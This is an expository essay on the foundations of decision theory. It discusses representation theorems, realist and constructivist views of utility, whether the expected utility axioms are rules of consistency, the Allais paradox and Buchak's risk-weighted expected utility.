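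This rule always ranks options in the same order as expected utility, because (9p + 1) × u − u = 9 × p × u, which gives every option nine times its expected utility.

Savage's theorem is still correct. Only one *probability* function fits her preferences when combined with a utility function in the standard way. Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. Anyone who wants to show that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability needs a further reason to regard the standard representation as the true one.

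*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, includes a rival description that is harder to dismiss because it also represents the traveller's beliefs as probabilities. Suppose she thinks rain only 50 per cent likely, but every outcome is worth 1.5 times its usual utility to her when it rains and half its usual utility when it is dry. The bet on rain is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75. Bangkok is worth 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75, so she is again indifferent. Savage's formula assumes that an outcome is equally valuable in every state, but her preferences can't establish that assumption. His axiom P3 requires only that she rank the outcomes in the same order whatever the weather, and on this description she does.

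### From preferences to states of mind

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems cannot explain what utilities and degrees of belief are or justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility.

In one example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because the theorem derives utilities from preferences alone, it assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

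The theorem does not show that nobody's preferences could diverge from his beliefs and desires like this. That is an extra claim about minds, and if it is an empirical claim about actual people, there is much evidence against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but would not make the same trip to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A more cautious theorist could claim only that if a person's preferences obeyed the axioms, the theorem would describe her mind correctly. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has any evidence about such people.

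The theorist could also define "utility" as the number that the theorem provides, which would make the claim true by definition. Most people would then have no utilities, because their preferences break the axioms somewhere. Those who did have utilities would maximize them automatically, so nobody could break a rule that required maximizing them.

The attempt to justify maximizing has a similar gap. If people's preferences ought to obey the axioms, it follows only that people ought to be *representable* as maximizers. Suppose drinking the old whisky in front of Jones has the highest expected utility, given what he believes and wants, but he prefers to pour it down the sink and does so. As long as all his preferences match those of some puritan who maximizes expected utility, he has broken no axiom. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the weaker conclusion, that people should act *as if* they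 maximized expected utility, only repeats the assumption that preferences should obey the axioms, so the theorem adds nothing to the justification.

This seems right as an objection to anyone who infers facts about desire from the theorem alone. It is less damaging to Ramsey, who was trying to measure belief and desire. Richard Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely separated measuring belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational belief and desire are like. A spring balance measures weight only if its spring stretches in proportion to the load, and you can't use its readings to prove that it does.

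### Is there anything to measure?

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Ralph Wedgwood criticizes the "neo-Humean" view that rational choices maximize a measure of the person's own preferences, whatever those preferences are for. He argues that no utility function can measure preferences if they are what neo-Humeans must take them to be. "Preferring" one thing to another could mean liking it more, choosing it or judging it better, and he finds a problem with each meaning.

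Even a reasonable person's likings often conflict. She might enjoy a man's company because he is witty and also dislike it because he is callous. Each of these feelings is a response to one aspect of a situation, so together they don't have to form a consistent ranking.

Choices depend on what else is available. In an example that Wedgwood adapts from Broome, someone is deciding between a career in the army and a career in the church. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, so both are eligible. If she is then offered a second army post that is identical except that it pays $500 more, the original post is no longer eligible, because the new one is clearly better, but the church remains eligible. If preferring one option to another means treating the first as eligible and the second as ineligible, she now prefers the church to the original army post, though she did not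 before. No fixed utilities for the two careers can represent both attitudes.

Uncertainty causes trouble for the view that a preference is a belief about which option is better. Suppose a woman thinks option X is slightly more likely than not to be better than option Y. She is also sure that X, if better, is only a little better, and that otherwise Y is far better. It would be rational for her to choose Y, although she thinks X is probably better. We could avoid this result by saying that she prefers the option with the higher *expected goodness*, which is its average goodness weighted by her degrees of belief. Preferences would then obey axioms such as Transitivity and Independence. But her beliefs about goodness would then guide her choice, and a utility function built from her preferences would be redundant. Wedgwood accepts this and concludes that rational choices maximize expected goodness.

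He also doubts that anyone could have the infinitely many preferences that the theorems require. A common response is to require only that the preferences a person has could be extended to a complete and coherent set. But there may be many ways to extend them, each with a different utility function, so on this view a perfectly rational person may have no single utility function.

A defender of the consistency reading can answer the argument about uncertainty by treating a preference as an overall verdict on which option is more worth choosing. The woman in the example has already reached a verdict in favour of Y, so her preference and her choice agree. In reply to a similar suggestion, Wedgwood argues that she could be uncertain about which option is better even in this overall sense, and that only expected goodness would explain why such judgments obey the axioms. But a verdict need not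 be a belief about some further fact, and one might be able to defend Independence directly, as a rule about which verdicts fit together, without a scale of goodness. Wedgwood's argument still challenges the axioms, because a theorist who rejects his scale needs another reason to accept them.

### Utility as a summary

*Constructivists*, who think that preferences define utility, can accept every rival representation described so far. If u only summarizes the traveller's preferences, v can summarize them too. A navigator can plot the same coast on two map projections, using the right rule for measuring distances on each, without having to decide which projection is the real one. Similarly, u and v both represent the traveller's preferences, provided that we take averages of u and geometric means of v.

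On this view, the traveller prefers Bangkok to some lottery for whatever reasons she has, such as the food or the weather. Bangkok has a higher utility because she prefers it, not the other way round. Holmes's case is not a problem for the view either, because his utilities still summarize his preferences correctly after the blow to the head and were never meant to describe his desires.

Constructivists can also agree with Meacham and Weisberg that the theorem does not justify the axioms. The theorem is still useful because it reduces infinitely many comparisons to a few numbers and a formula. As Buchak notes, it also lets people who disagree about whether to maximize expected utility argue about the axioms instead. On the consistency reading, people can still break the rule of maximizing expected utility by having preferences that conflict.

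This reply succeeds, but it makes the rule less appealing. Maximizing sounds rational because more of a good thing is better than less, but utility here only summarizes preferences and isn't a good that one can have more of. Any reason to follow the rule must therefore come from the axioms. No single choice can violate the rule on its own, either, because any option maximizes expected utility for *some* utilities and probabilities.

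### What realists about utility add

The philosopher Paul Weirich defends a stronger principle. In his view, the rule to maximize expected utility applies to each choice individually and requires more than consistency among choices. Each choice must follow the person's preferences, and those preferences explain why the choice is rational.

A constructivist can accept part of this. If the traveller prefers Bangkok but absent-mindedly books Amsterdam, her choice does not fit her preference, and we can see this without looking at her other choices. But a constructivist cannot criticize Jones in this way, because he prefers to pour away the whisky and does so. To criticize him, one has to say that his preference does not fit his desires. *Realists* about utility can say this, because they think preferences reveal a quantity, such as strength of desire, that exists independently of those preferences.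 Their view makes better sense of Jones, who seems to have gone wrong as soon as he pours the whisky away.

Realists then have to explain which of the rival representations is true. Zynda considers the answer that only what all the rivals have in common is real. For beliefs, that may be only a ranking of events from less to more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we also need to say that a person thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, for instance to explain why she decides at once which of two propositions to bet on.

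*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a better answer, by comparison with length. When two rods are laid end to end, their lengths in metres add up. If we instead recorded each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, we would multiply the numbers. The law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it would also look different, though springs would behave as before. Addition on the metre scale still corresponds to something real about rods, even though the new scale uses multiplication in its place. Similarly, p and 9p + 1 can describe the same degree of belief, as long as the formula for evaluating options changes to match. The description on which rain is only 50 per cent likely is different, because it explains the same preferences by a different combination of belief and desire.

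By this test, averages of u and geometric means of v are also two ways of writing the same thing. But if desires exist independently of preferences, as a realist believes, there could be other evidence of how strong they are. Suppose this evidence showed that the traveller's desires for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have strengths of 1, 2.117 and 2.718. A 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam, would then have a higher average strength than Bangkok, 2.289 against 2.117, yet she is indifferent between them. A realist who calls her irrational has to argue that people should average the strengths of their desires. The theorem can't support that claim, because her preferences already obey every axiom.

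### Harsanyi, Sen and the sum of utilities

The disagreement has consequences for ethics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used expected utility theory to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. He assumed that each person's preferences obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, as do those of an observer judging on behalf of society, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. It follows that the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, plus a constant.

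The proof relies on the assumption about indifference, which implies that the observer's utility for an option depends only on each person's utility for it. If we mix two options in some proportion, the expected utility of the mixture, for each person and for the observer, is the average of the two options' utilities, weighted in that proportion. Only a linear formula, which is a weighted sum, preserves these averages. To get equal weights and a positive contribution from each person, Harsanyi needed further assumptions, including a way to compare different people's scales.

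Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Suppose two travellers both have the utilities u, on comparable scales, but their welfare is their enjoyment, which is again 0 units in Amsterdam, 50 in Bangkok and 100 in Cardiff. A charity can send both to Bangkok, or one to Cardiff and the other to Amsterdam. Harsanyi's sum is higher if both go to Bangkok, at 1.5 rather than 1. But total enjoyment is 100 units either way, so a utilitarian who cares about enjoyment is indifferent. Unlike a traditional utilitarian, Harsanyi's observer gives extra weight to the first 50 units each person receives.

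We also don't have to describe the observer as adding utilities. If we describe both travellers with v instead of u, the same observer ranks the charity's plans by *multiplying* their numbers, which gives 2.117 × 2.117 = 4.48 for Bangkok and 2.718 × 1 = 2.72 for the other plan. John Weymark pressed this kind of objection in 1991. If the utilities only summarize preferences, there is no fact about whether the observer adds or multiplies, so the theorem can't show that utilitarians are right to add.

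Harsanyi replied that the risks a person will take show how important the outcomes are to her. On his view, the traveller's answer about Bangkok shows that going there instead of Amsterdam matters three times as much to her as going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok. This realist claim may be true, but it needs support from outside the theorem, because another traveller might give the same answer merely out of caution. Until the charity knows which explanation is correct, it can use the travellers' utilities to predict which lotteries they would prefer, but not to work out which plan would do them more good.

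## Are the axioms rules of consistency?

If preferences define utilities, the rule to maximize expected utility can have no more authority than the axioms behind it. Decision theorists have often compared the axioms' authority with that of logic. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, quotes Ramsey describing his own work as an enquiry into "the logic of partial belief". Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of his 1954 book, regards his first axiom as "a logic-like criterion of consistency in decision situations".

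Savage thought logic is useful mainly because it lets people find inconsistencies among their beliefs and work out what else those beliefs commit them to. He wanted to use his axioms in the same way, "to police my own decisions for consistency" and to base complicated decisions on simpler ones. The traveller did the latter when she used her answer about Bangkok to work out which of two unfamiliar tickets to prefer.

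### Can preferences contradict each other?

Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, so anyone who believes both must be wrong about one of them. It is less clear what is wrong with a person whose preferences conflict. The philosopher David Hume held that desires and other passions simply exist, and that reason can criticize them only when they rest on a false belief. On this view, as Sugden points out, passions cannot be inconsistent with one another. A critic of someone's preferences would have to show that they rest on inconsistent beliefs.

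If we treat preferences as judgments about which option is more choiceworthy, someone who prefers tea to coffee and also coffee to tea seems to contradict herself. But the axioms mostly concern preferences about different pairs of options. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no two of her judgments contradict each other. To derive a contradiction, we need the further premise that "more choiceworthy" is transitive, which is the axiom we were trying to justify.

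Savage hoped the definition of preference would help. For him, preferring A to B means, loosely, that one would choose A if only A and B were available. It follows that nobody can prefer A to B and also B to A. Savage says the definition also suggests Transitivity, but Transitivity does not follow from it, because the three choices belong to three different situations. A person can choose A over B, B over C, and still choose C over A.

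Savage admitted that he could say little to a critic who makes no mistakes in logic but would rather follow her own tastes than his axioms. He reported that when he notices a cycle in his preferences, he feels much as he does when he notices a contradiction in his beliefs, and then finds that he no longer holds at least one of the three preferences. People often violate the axioms, but many theorists think this is irrelevant to the argument. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) disagrees, and argues that Savage relied heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. The objection has some force here, since how people react to their own cycles is an empirical question, and Savage's report gives someone who feels no discomfort no reason to change.

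Sugden tentatively suggests a better account of how decisions can conflict. When a person decides for a reason, she commits herself to that reason in other decisions too. Two decisions are inconsistent if no single set of reasons could determine both. This account doesn't require preferences to be true or false, and we can apply it to each axiom by asking whether one set of reasons could support the preferences that the axiom forbids.

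### What a rule of consistency looks like

Requirements of structural rationality, like the one the traveller broke in the Bangkok case, usually concern combinations of attitudes, can be applied without judging the reasons for each attitude, and hold whatever the attitudes are about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal would reject the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, yet both can agree that Ravi's beliefs are inconsistent.

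The marks have exceptions. Broome suggests that a single belief of the form "p and not p" is structurally irrational by itself. A combination of attitudes can also be faulty for substantive reasons, as when someone intends to go to a job interview and to wear swim shorts tomorrow. One has to know something about job interviews to see the problem.

A rule can also have all three marks without being a rule of consistency. One example is the rule that if you prefer x to y, you must prefer any lottery whose worst prize is x to any lottery whose worst prize is y. This rule concerns combinations of preferences, requires no judgement of the reasons for them and applies to any prizes. The traveller breaks it if she prefers a 99 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 1 per cent chance of Amsterdam to a certain trip to Bangkok. But nobody would call her inconsistent, because all her preferences fit a single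 reason, which is that the risk of Amsterdam is small enough to be worth taking. So an axiom should have the three marks and also forbid only combinations of preferences that no single set of reasons could support.

### Transitivity

Transitivity has the marks of a consistency rule, since it concerns three preferences, whatever they are about, and does not determine which of them should change when they conflict. Broome argues that they conflict because transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". If Ann is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Carl, then Carl can't be taller than Ann, and anyone who thinks he is has misunderstood the word "taller" or lost track of the facts. If preferences are judgments about which option is better, a cycle of preferences is a contradiction in the same sense.

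The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects this because he thinks the considerations relevant to a comparison can change from one pair of options to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a buyer comparing three cars. Speed is the most salient feature when she compares A with B, and B is at least as fast. Safety is the most salient when she compares B with C, and C is at least as safe. Beauty is the most salient when she compares A with C, and A is more beautiful. She therefore considers B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but prefers A to C.

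Broome would reply that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which other car it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer perceives the car, the description of the option should include that. Otherwise the comparison makes no difference to the option. Transitivity holds in both cases.

Broome and Temkin disagree about whether an option has a degree of value that doesn't depend on what it is compared with. For cars, Broome's view is more plausible. Car A's safety still matters when the alternative is car B, even if the buyer is thinking about speed, so her judgment leaves something out. Temkin needs cases in which a consideration is relevant to one comparison and irrelevant to another, not just cases in which people overlook it.

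Sugden describes a case of this kind. Cathy would choose bet f over bet g, g over h, and h over f, because she cares about regret. To see how regret could lead to these choices, suppose that one of three equally good horses will win a race, and that the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red wins | Blue wins | Green wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| g | £30 | £10 | £20 |
| h | £10 | £20 | £30 |

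If Cathy chooses g over f and Blue wins, she finds out that f would have paid £20 more. If she chooses f and Red or Green wins, she misses out on only £10. If she finds a £20 regret more than twice as bad as a £10 regret, she chooses f over g. The same reasoning leads her to choose g over h and h over f.

One reason supports all three choices, so they seem consistent on Sugden's own account of inconsistency. Hume could not criticize them either, since regret is only another passion. Cathy's defenders can also claim that she doesn't violate Transitivity, because having £20 after turning down £30 is a different outcome from having £20 after turning down £10. But if descriptions of outcomes can include such comparisons, it is unclear which cycles the axiom still forbids. Calling Cathy inconsistent requires first deciding whether she may reasonably care about regret, but a purely structural test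 was supposed to require no judgment about her reasons.

Her choices also conflict with the theory's assumption that only the final probabilities of the prizes matter, which *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls the reduction principle. Each bet gives her an equal chance of £10, £20 and £30, so under this principle she would be indifferent among all three. Allais and Savage argued in Paris in 1952 about whether rational people must obey Independence, and the paper suggests that their dispute can be refocused on Transitivity and the reduction principle.

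### Completeness

A person violates Completeness if she has no view on how two options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Someone who can't rank these has a gap in her preferences, but the gap doesn't conflict with anything. Similarly, logical consistency rules out believing both a statement and its denial, but it doesn't require an opinion about every statement.

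Lacking an attitude can be structurally irrational. A person who intends to shop today and believes that she has to get on her bike now to do so, but doesn't intend to get on it, is incoherent because her other attitudes require the intention she lacks. Completeness, however, requires a preference between every two options even from someone who has no other preferences.

Sugden gives the example of Jane, who has to choose between £10 for certain and £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She wants the £15,000 very much, but her chance of getting it is only 1 in 1,024, and she cannot see how to balance these considerations. She isn't indifferent between the two options. If she were, she would prefer the certain sum once a penny was added to it, which is a test for indifference that Savage himself proposes. Yet she is just as undecided between £10.01 and the gamble, even though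 she is sure that she prefers £10.01 to £10.

Jane still has to choose, and her choice may depend on how someone words the options. Sugden thinks she is not irrational even then. She has no false beliefs and has made nothing like an error of logic, and she does not offer the wording as a *reason* for her choice. Her desires don't provide enough information to work out an answer. Sugden grants that having reasons for all one's choices might be an ideal of rationality or autonomy, but a person can fall short of that ideal without any conflict among the reasons she has.

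Savage considered giving up Completeness but conjectured that this "would prove a blind alley", because the theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism. That may be a good reason for a theorist to keep the axiom, but it does not show that Jane has made a mistake.

Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that a person could fill the gaps in them without violating any other requirement. Jane's preferences meet this condition because she could consistently rank the gamble above both sums, below both or between them.

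The weaker demand still rules out a lot. Suppose another traveller prefers Bangkok to a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, and prefers a 90 per cent chance of Cardiff to Bangkok, but has no view about the chances in between. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, any utility for Bangkok between 0.6 and 0.9 fits her preferences, so she can fill the gap in many ways. Suppose she also prefers an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam to a 46 per cent chance of Cardiff. Half of Bangkok's utility must then be more than 0.46, so Bangkok's utility must be more than 0.92. But it must also be less than 0.9, because she prefers the 90 per cent chance of Cardiff to Bangkok, so she will break an axiom however she fills the gaps. Extendibility therefore looks much more like a rule of consistency than Completeness does, although it is only as defensible as the other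 axioms that the completed preferences must obey.

### Independence

Whether a person prefers bread or rice may depend on whether she also has butter, because bread and butter complement each other. The independence axiom seems to assume that preferences among lotteries are different. If she prefers L to M, it isn't clear why adding the same chance of N to both shouldn't change her preference, as the butter might.

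Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, answers that the prizes of a lottery exclude one another. In a coin toss, a person who gets the prize for heads does not also get the prize for tails, so the two can't complement each other. The HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a page on the history of economics, gives an example with two travel agencies. One offers a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and the customer prefers Paris. Both then change their offers to an 80 per cent chance of the old ticket and a 20 per cent chance of vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers go well with a trip to London, but this gives her no reason to switch to the second agency, because she would get them instead of the ticket.

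According to Moscati, Samuelson came to accept expected utility through letters he exchanged with Savage, Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak in 1950, and Savage revised his initial reasons for supporting it because of the same letters.

The argument about exclusive prizes removes one reason for violating Independence, but it works against other reasons only if two assumptions hold. One is that prizes a person might have won don't affect how good it is to get the prize she wins. Regret and disappointment are counterexamples unless the prize's description includes them. The other is that the value of a lottery depends on its prizes taken one at a time. A person may accept that she will get only one prize and still care about a feature of the whole lottery, such as whether it guarantees a tolerable result. She might prefer a guaranteed trip to Bangkok over an 80 per cent chance of a trip to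 Cardiff because Bangkok is guaranteed, and lose that reason once a large chance of Amsterdam is added to both options. Allais's examples appeal to preferences of this kind.

Savage's case for the Sure Thing Principle begins with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it without waiting for the result. Savage knows of no other "extralogical" principle of decision that people accept so readily, except perhaps the requirement that preferences form an order.

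The businessman's reasoning is compelling, but it supports less than P2 requires. If the election settles how good the purchase will be, buying is better whoever wins, and people who care about risk can agree that he should buy. But P2 also covers cases in which the outcome is still uncertain after the event is known. It requires his preference given a Republican win to stay the same whatever he would get if the Democrat won. Savage thinks any reasonable interpretation of "preferring f to g, given that an event occurs" has this consequence. Someone who cares about a gamble as a whole would deny this, because what happens if the Democrat wins is part of the gamble.

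Independence looks like a structural requirement because it relates one preference to another and applies to any prizes. It also follows from consistency for a person who already evaluates lotteries one outcome at a time, since an outcome that both lotteries share gives her no reason to prefer either one. But other people may evaluate lotteries differently and still have a single set of reasons for all their preferences. If doing so is irrational, then rationality requires a particular way of weighing outcomes, and the rule to maximize expected utility is substantive in the weaker of the two senses.

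### Continuity and the rest of Savage's axioms

Continuity forbids treating one outcome as infinitely better than another. Some people who claim to do this are inconsistent, such as a man who says that nothing is worth any risk of death and then crosses a busy road to buy a newspaper. But not everyone who rejects Continuity is inconsistent in this way. Pascal's argument for wagering on God, for example, assumes that eternal life has infinite value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

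Imagine a believer who ranks lotteries by their chance of eternal life and considers wealth only to break ties. She prefers eternal life to riches and riches to poverty, but would give up guaranteed riches for a gamble between eternal life and poverty, however small the chance of eternal life. Her preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy Independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one cannot reverse their order on either standard. They violate only Continuity, and the same clear reasons explain all her preferences. Her critics have to argue that eternal life isn't worth so much, which is a question about her reasons.

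The believer is consistent but violates Continuity, which every expected utility maximizer satisfies, so no assignment of ordinary numbers represents her as maximizing expected utility. This is a serious problem for the consistency reading. A theorist could represent her with two numbers per outcome, comparing the second only when the first are tied. Consistency would then be equivalent to a more general rule than expected utility maximization.

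Savage deals with apparent violations of P3 as in the lemonade example, by describing the outcomes more fully. P3 is then more a test of whether the theorist has described the outcomes fully than a test of the person.

P4 looks more like a rule of consistency. If someone bets on the brown egg rather than the white one for a prize of a dollar, because the brown egg is more likely to be good, she has the same reason to bet on it for a penny. Switching to the white egg would conflict with that reason, unless the prize is now too small for the choice to be worth her attention.

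The remaining axioms, P5 and P6, serve the proof. Savage calls P5 "innocuous" because a situation in which a person cares about nothing would be too trivial to study. In place of P6, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had assumed that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought critics could fairly call this assumption ad hoc, and P6 seemed easier to accept. Suppose you would rather bet on one event than on another. You could surely find a coin, fair or not, and toss it enough times that you would still prefer the first bet even if the second also won on any single sequence of results. This may well be true, but it is a claim about which coins are available and what people believe about them.

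P6 also rules out some beliefs that don't look inconsistent. The mathematician Bernard Koopman held that a possible event is always more probable than an impossible one, even if both have a numerical probability of zero. For example, the exact tip of a bullet could hit an infinitely thin line on a wall. Under P6, this is more probable than an impossible event only if its numerical probability is greater than zero. Savage thought the choice between the two idealizations was "entirely a matter of taste", and he did not accuse Koopman of inconsistency.

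Theorists often call conditions such as P5 and P6 *structural axioms*, because they concern the structure of the options and events. The name is confusing, because structural rationality does not require anyone to satisfy them.

| Axiom | What it forbids | Best case that it is consistency | Best case that it is more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | "Better" is transitive by its meaning, so the judgments contradict one another | Different considerations may matter in different comparisons |
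| Completeness | Having no view about two options | Choices without a preference lack a determining reason | A gap conflicts with nothing, and extendibility is enough |
| Independence and P2 | Reversing a preference because of a shared third prospect | Prizes that exclude each other cannot complement each other | A person may care about features of the whole lottery |
| Continuity | Treating an outcome as infinitely better or worse than others | Most people who claim to do so take small risks every day | The believer has one clear set of reasons for all her preferences |
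| P5 and P6 | Caring about nothing; having no sufficiently fine events | Easy to satisfy for anyone who cares about something and can toss a coin | They serve the proof, and a consistent person can break them |

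## Is it inconsistent to care about risk?

Maurice Allais believed that a sensible person could break Independence deliberately, and in 1952 he devised a pair of choices to show how. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, but $2,400 and $2,500 make the arithmetic easier. In each of these gambles, someone draws one of 100 tickets at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
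|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

When choosing between A and B, many people take B, because it guarantees $2,400 and an extra $100 isn't worth the risk of getting nothing. But when choosing between C and D, the same people take C. They will probably win nothing either way, and 33 winning tickets seem almost as good as 34, so they go for the larger prize.

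No utility function over money fits both preferences. Let u be any such function. If a person prefers B to A, then

u(2,400) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.33 × u(2,500).

If she also prefers C to D, then

0.67 × u(0) + 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.66 × u(0) + 0.34 × u(2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 × u(0) from both sides gives

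0.01 × u(0) + 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400).

This is the reverse of the second line. The contradiction arises whatever numbers u assigns, so we can't remove it by supposing that money is worth less to her the more she has.

The table also shows that she breaks Savage's Sure Thing Principle. On tickets 35–100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other 34 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. The principle therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) explains that Independence requires this too, but only if we can reduce two draws to one, as in the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

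Since about 1980, most decision theorists have treated Allais's problem as experimental evidence that people don't maximize expected utility. Mongin argues that Allais meant it as an argument about "the rational man" and not "the real man". Allais claimed that very prudent people would choose as described, including some who understood probability well. If he was right, these preferences are a problem for expected utility as a standard of rationality, no matter how many people have them.

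### Savage's change of mind

Savage himself at first reacted as Allais expected. In the version of the problem in Savage's book, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

He then wrote both choices out as tickets and noticed that his decision made no difference on 89 of them. On the other 11, both choices came down to whether he would exchange $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000, and he would not. So he kept his first preference, reversed his second, and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

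Ignoring the 89 tickets is reasonable only for someone who already accepts the Sure Thing Principle. Savage accepted it, so his first reactions conflicted with the principle, and he had to change one or the other. Allais could reply that the 89 tickets matter to the first choice because they help make the $500,000 certain. Savage's reasoning explains why he should have changed his own mind, but it does not show that Allais made a mistake.

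### Two kinds of caution

Expected utility theory allows people to be cautious. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 20 per cent chance of £1,000, though the gamble pays £200 on average. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, so she maximizes expected utility by taking the £100. On this account, she is cautious because additional money matters less to her as she gets richer.

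But people can also be cautious because they dislike risk itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worthless to her. The other would enjoy every cup equally, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at a much larger prize. Expected utility theory has to represent both drinkers by giving the second cup less utility than the first. This misdescribes the other drinker if utility is supposed to measure how much she values coffee.

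Explaining all caution by diminishing utility also has odd consequences for large bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximizer who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Many people would decline the small bet, but few would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1 billion.

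Constructivists define utility by preferences, so the coffee drinkers pose no difficulty for them. Allais's problem does, because a person who prefers B and C has no utility function over money.

### Buchak's rule

Lara Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, separates how much a person values outcomes from how she treats risk. To apply it, first put a gamble's outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the gamble is then

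REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of her chance of getting it. This *risk function*, r, never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r is convex, so it lies below p for every probability between 0 and 1, and she gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability.

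Suppose a woman values every dollar equally, so that utility is simply money, and has the risk function r(p) = p^1.2. Then

A: 0 + 0.99^1.2 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.2 × 100 ≈ 2,371.2 + 26.4 ≈ 2,398

B: 2,400

C: 0 + 0.33^1.2 × 2,500 ≈ 661

D: 0 + 0.34^1.2 × 2,400 ≈ 658

So she prefers B to A and C to D, exactly as Allais described, and she uses one rule throughout.

In both choices, the riskier gamble pays an extra $100 on tickets 2–34, which is worth 26.4 to her, but pays nothing on ticket 1. Losing the prize on ticket 1 matters more to her in the first choice because it removes a guarantee. Her chance of at least $2,400 falls from 100 to 99 per cent, a loss worth 28.8 to her. In the second choice, the chance falls from 34 to 33 per cent, a loss worth only 23.1.

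Caution doesn't always produce this pattern. If r(p) = p², for example, she prefers B and D, and so obeys the Sure Thing Principle in this pair of choices. If utility is money and r is a power of p, the pattern appears only if the power is between about 1.16 and 1.37.

Allais proposed adding a term to expected utility for how widely a gamble's possible results are spread, so that riskiness counts as good or bad in its own right. Buchak's cautious person needn't dislike risk in itself. According to Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013), a person has to settle how much she values each outcome, how likely each act is to produce it, and how much worse a worst case she would accept for a chance of something better. Under expected utility theory, the last answer is the same for everyone, but Buchak thinks each person may decide it for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the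 risk function to a policy for sharing benefits among one's possible future selves that can give extra weight to the selves who do badly.

Buchak concludes that people who follow the rule take effective means to their ends. The woman in the example wants money, has accurate beliefs about the tickets, and never chooses a gamble when another would pay more on every ticket. A critic who wants to show that her choices serve her ends badly needs a standard for judging gambles as means. Using expected utility as that standard would assume what the critic is trying to prove.

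Long-run results might provide such a standard. A pays $2,409 on average, $9 more than B, so a person who always took A would almost certainly end up richer over 10,000 draws. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses this argument for expected utility and notes its limits. For example, an investor who stakes all her money each time soon has none left to invest. The woman can also accept this argument when it is applied to long series. If she were offered 10,000 draws of A or 10,000 draws of B as a package, her rule would favour A, because so many draws of A together have very little risk. It doesn't follow that she should take A when there is only one draw.

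### What is inconsistent in that?

Like expected utility, Buchak's rule has a representation theorem. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms, those preferences determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive linear transformation. So the rule can also be read as a consistency requirement, which a person meets if their preferences match the ranking the rule gives for some utilities, probabilities and risk function.

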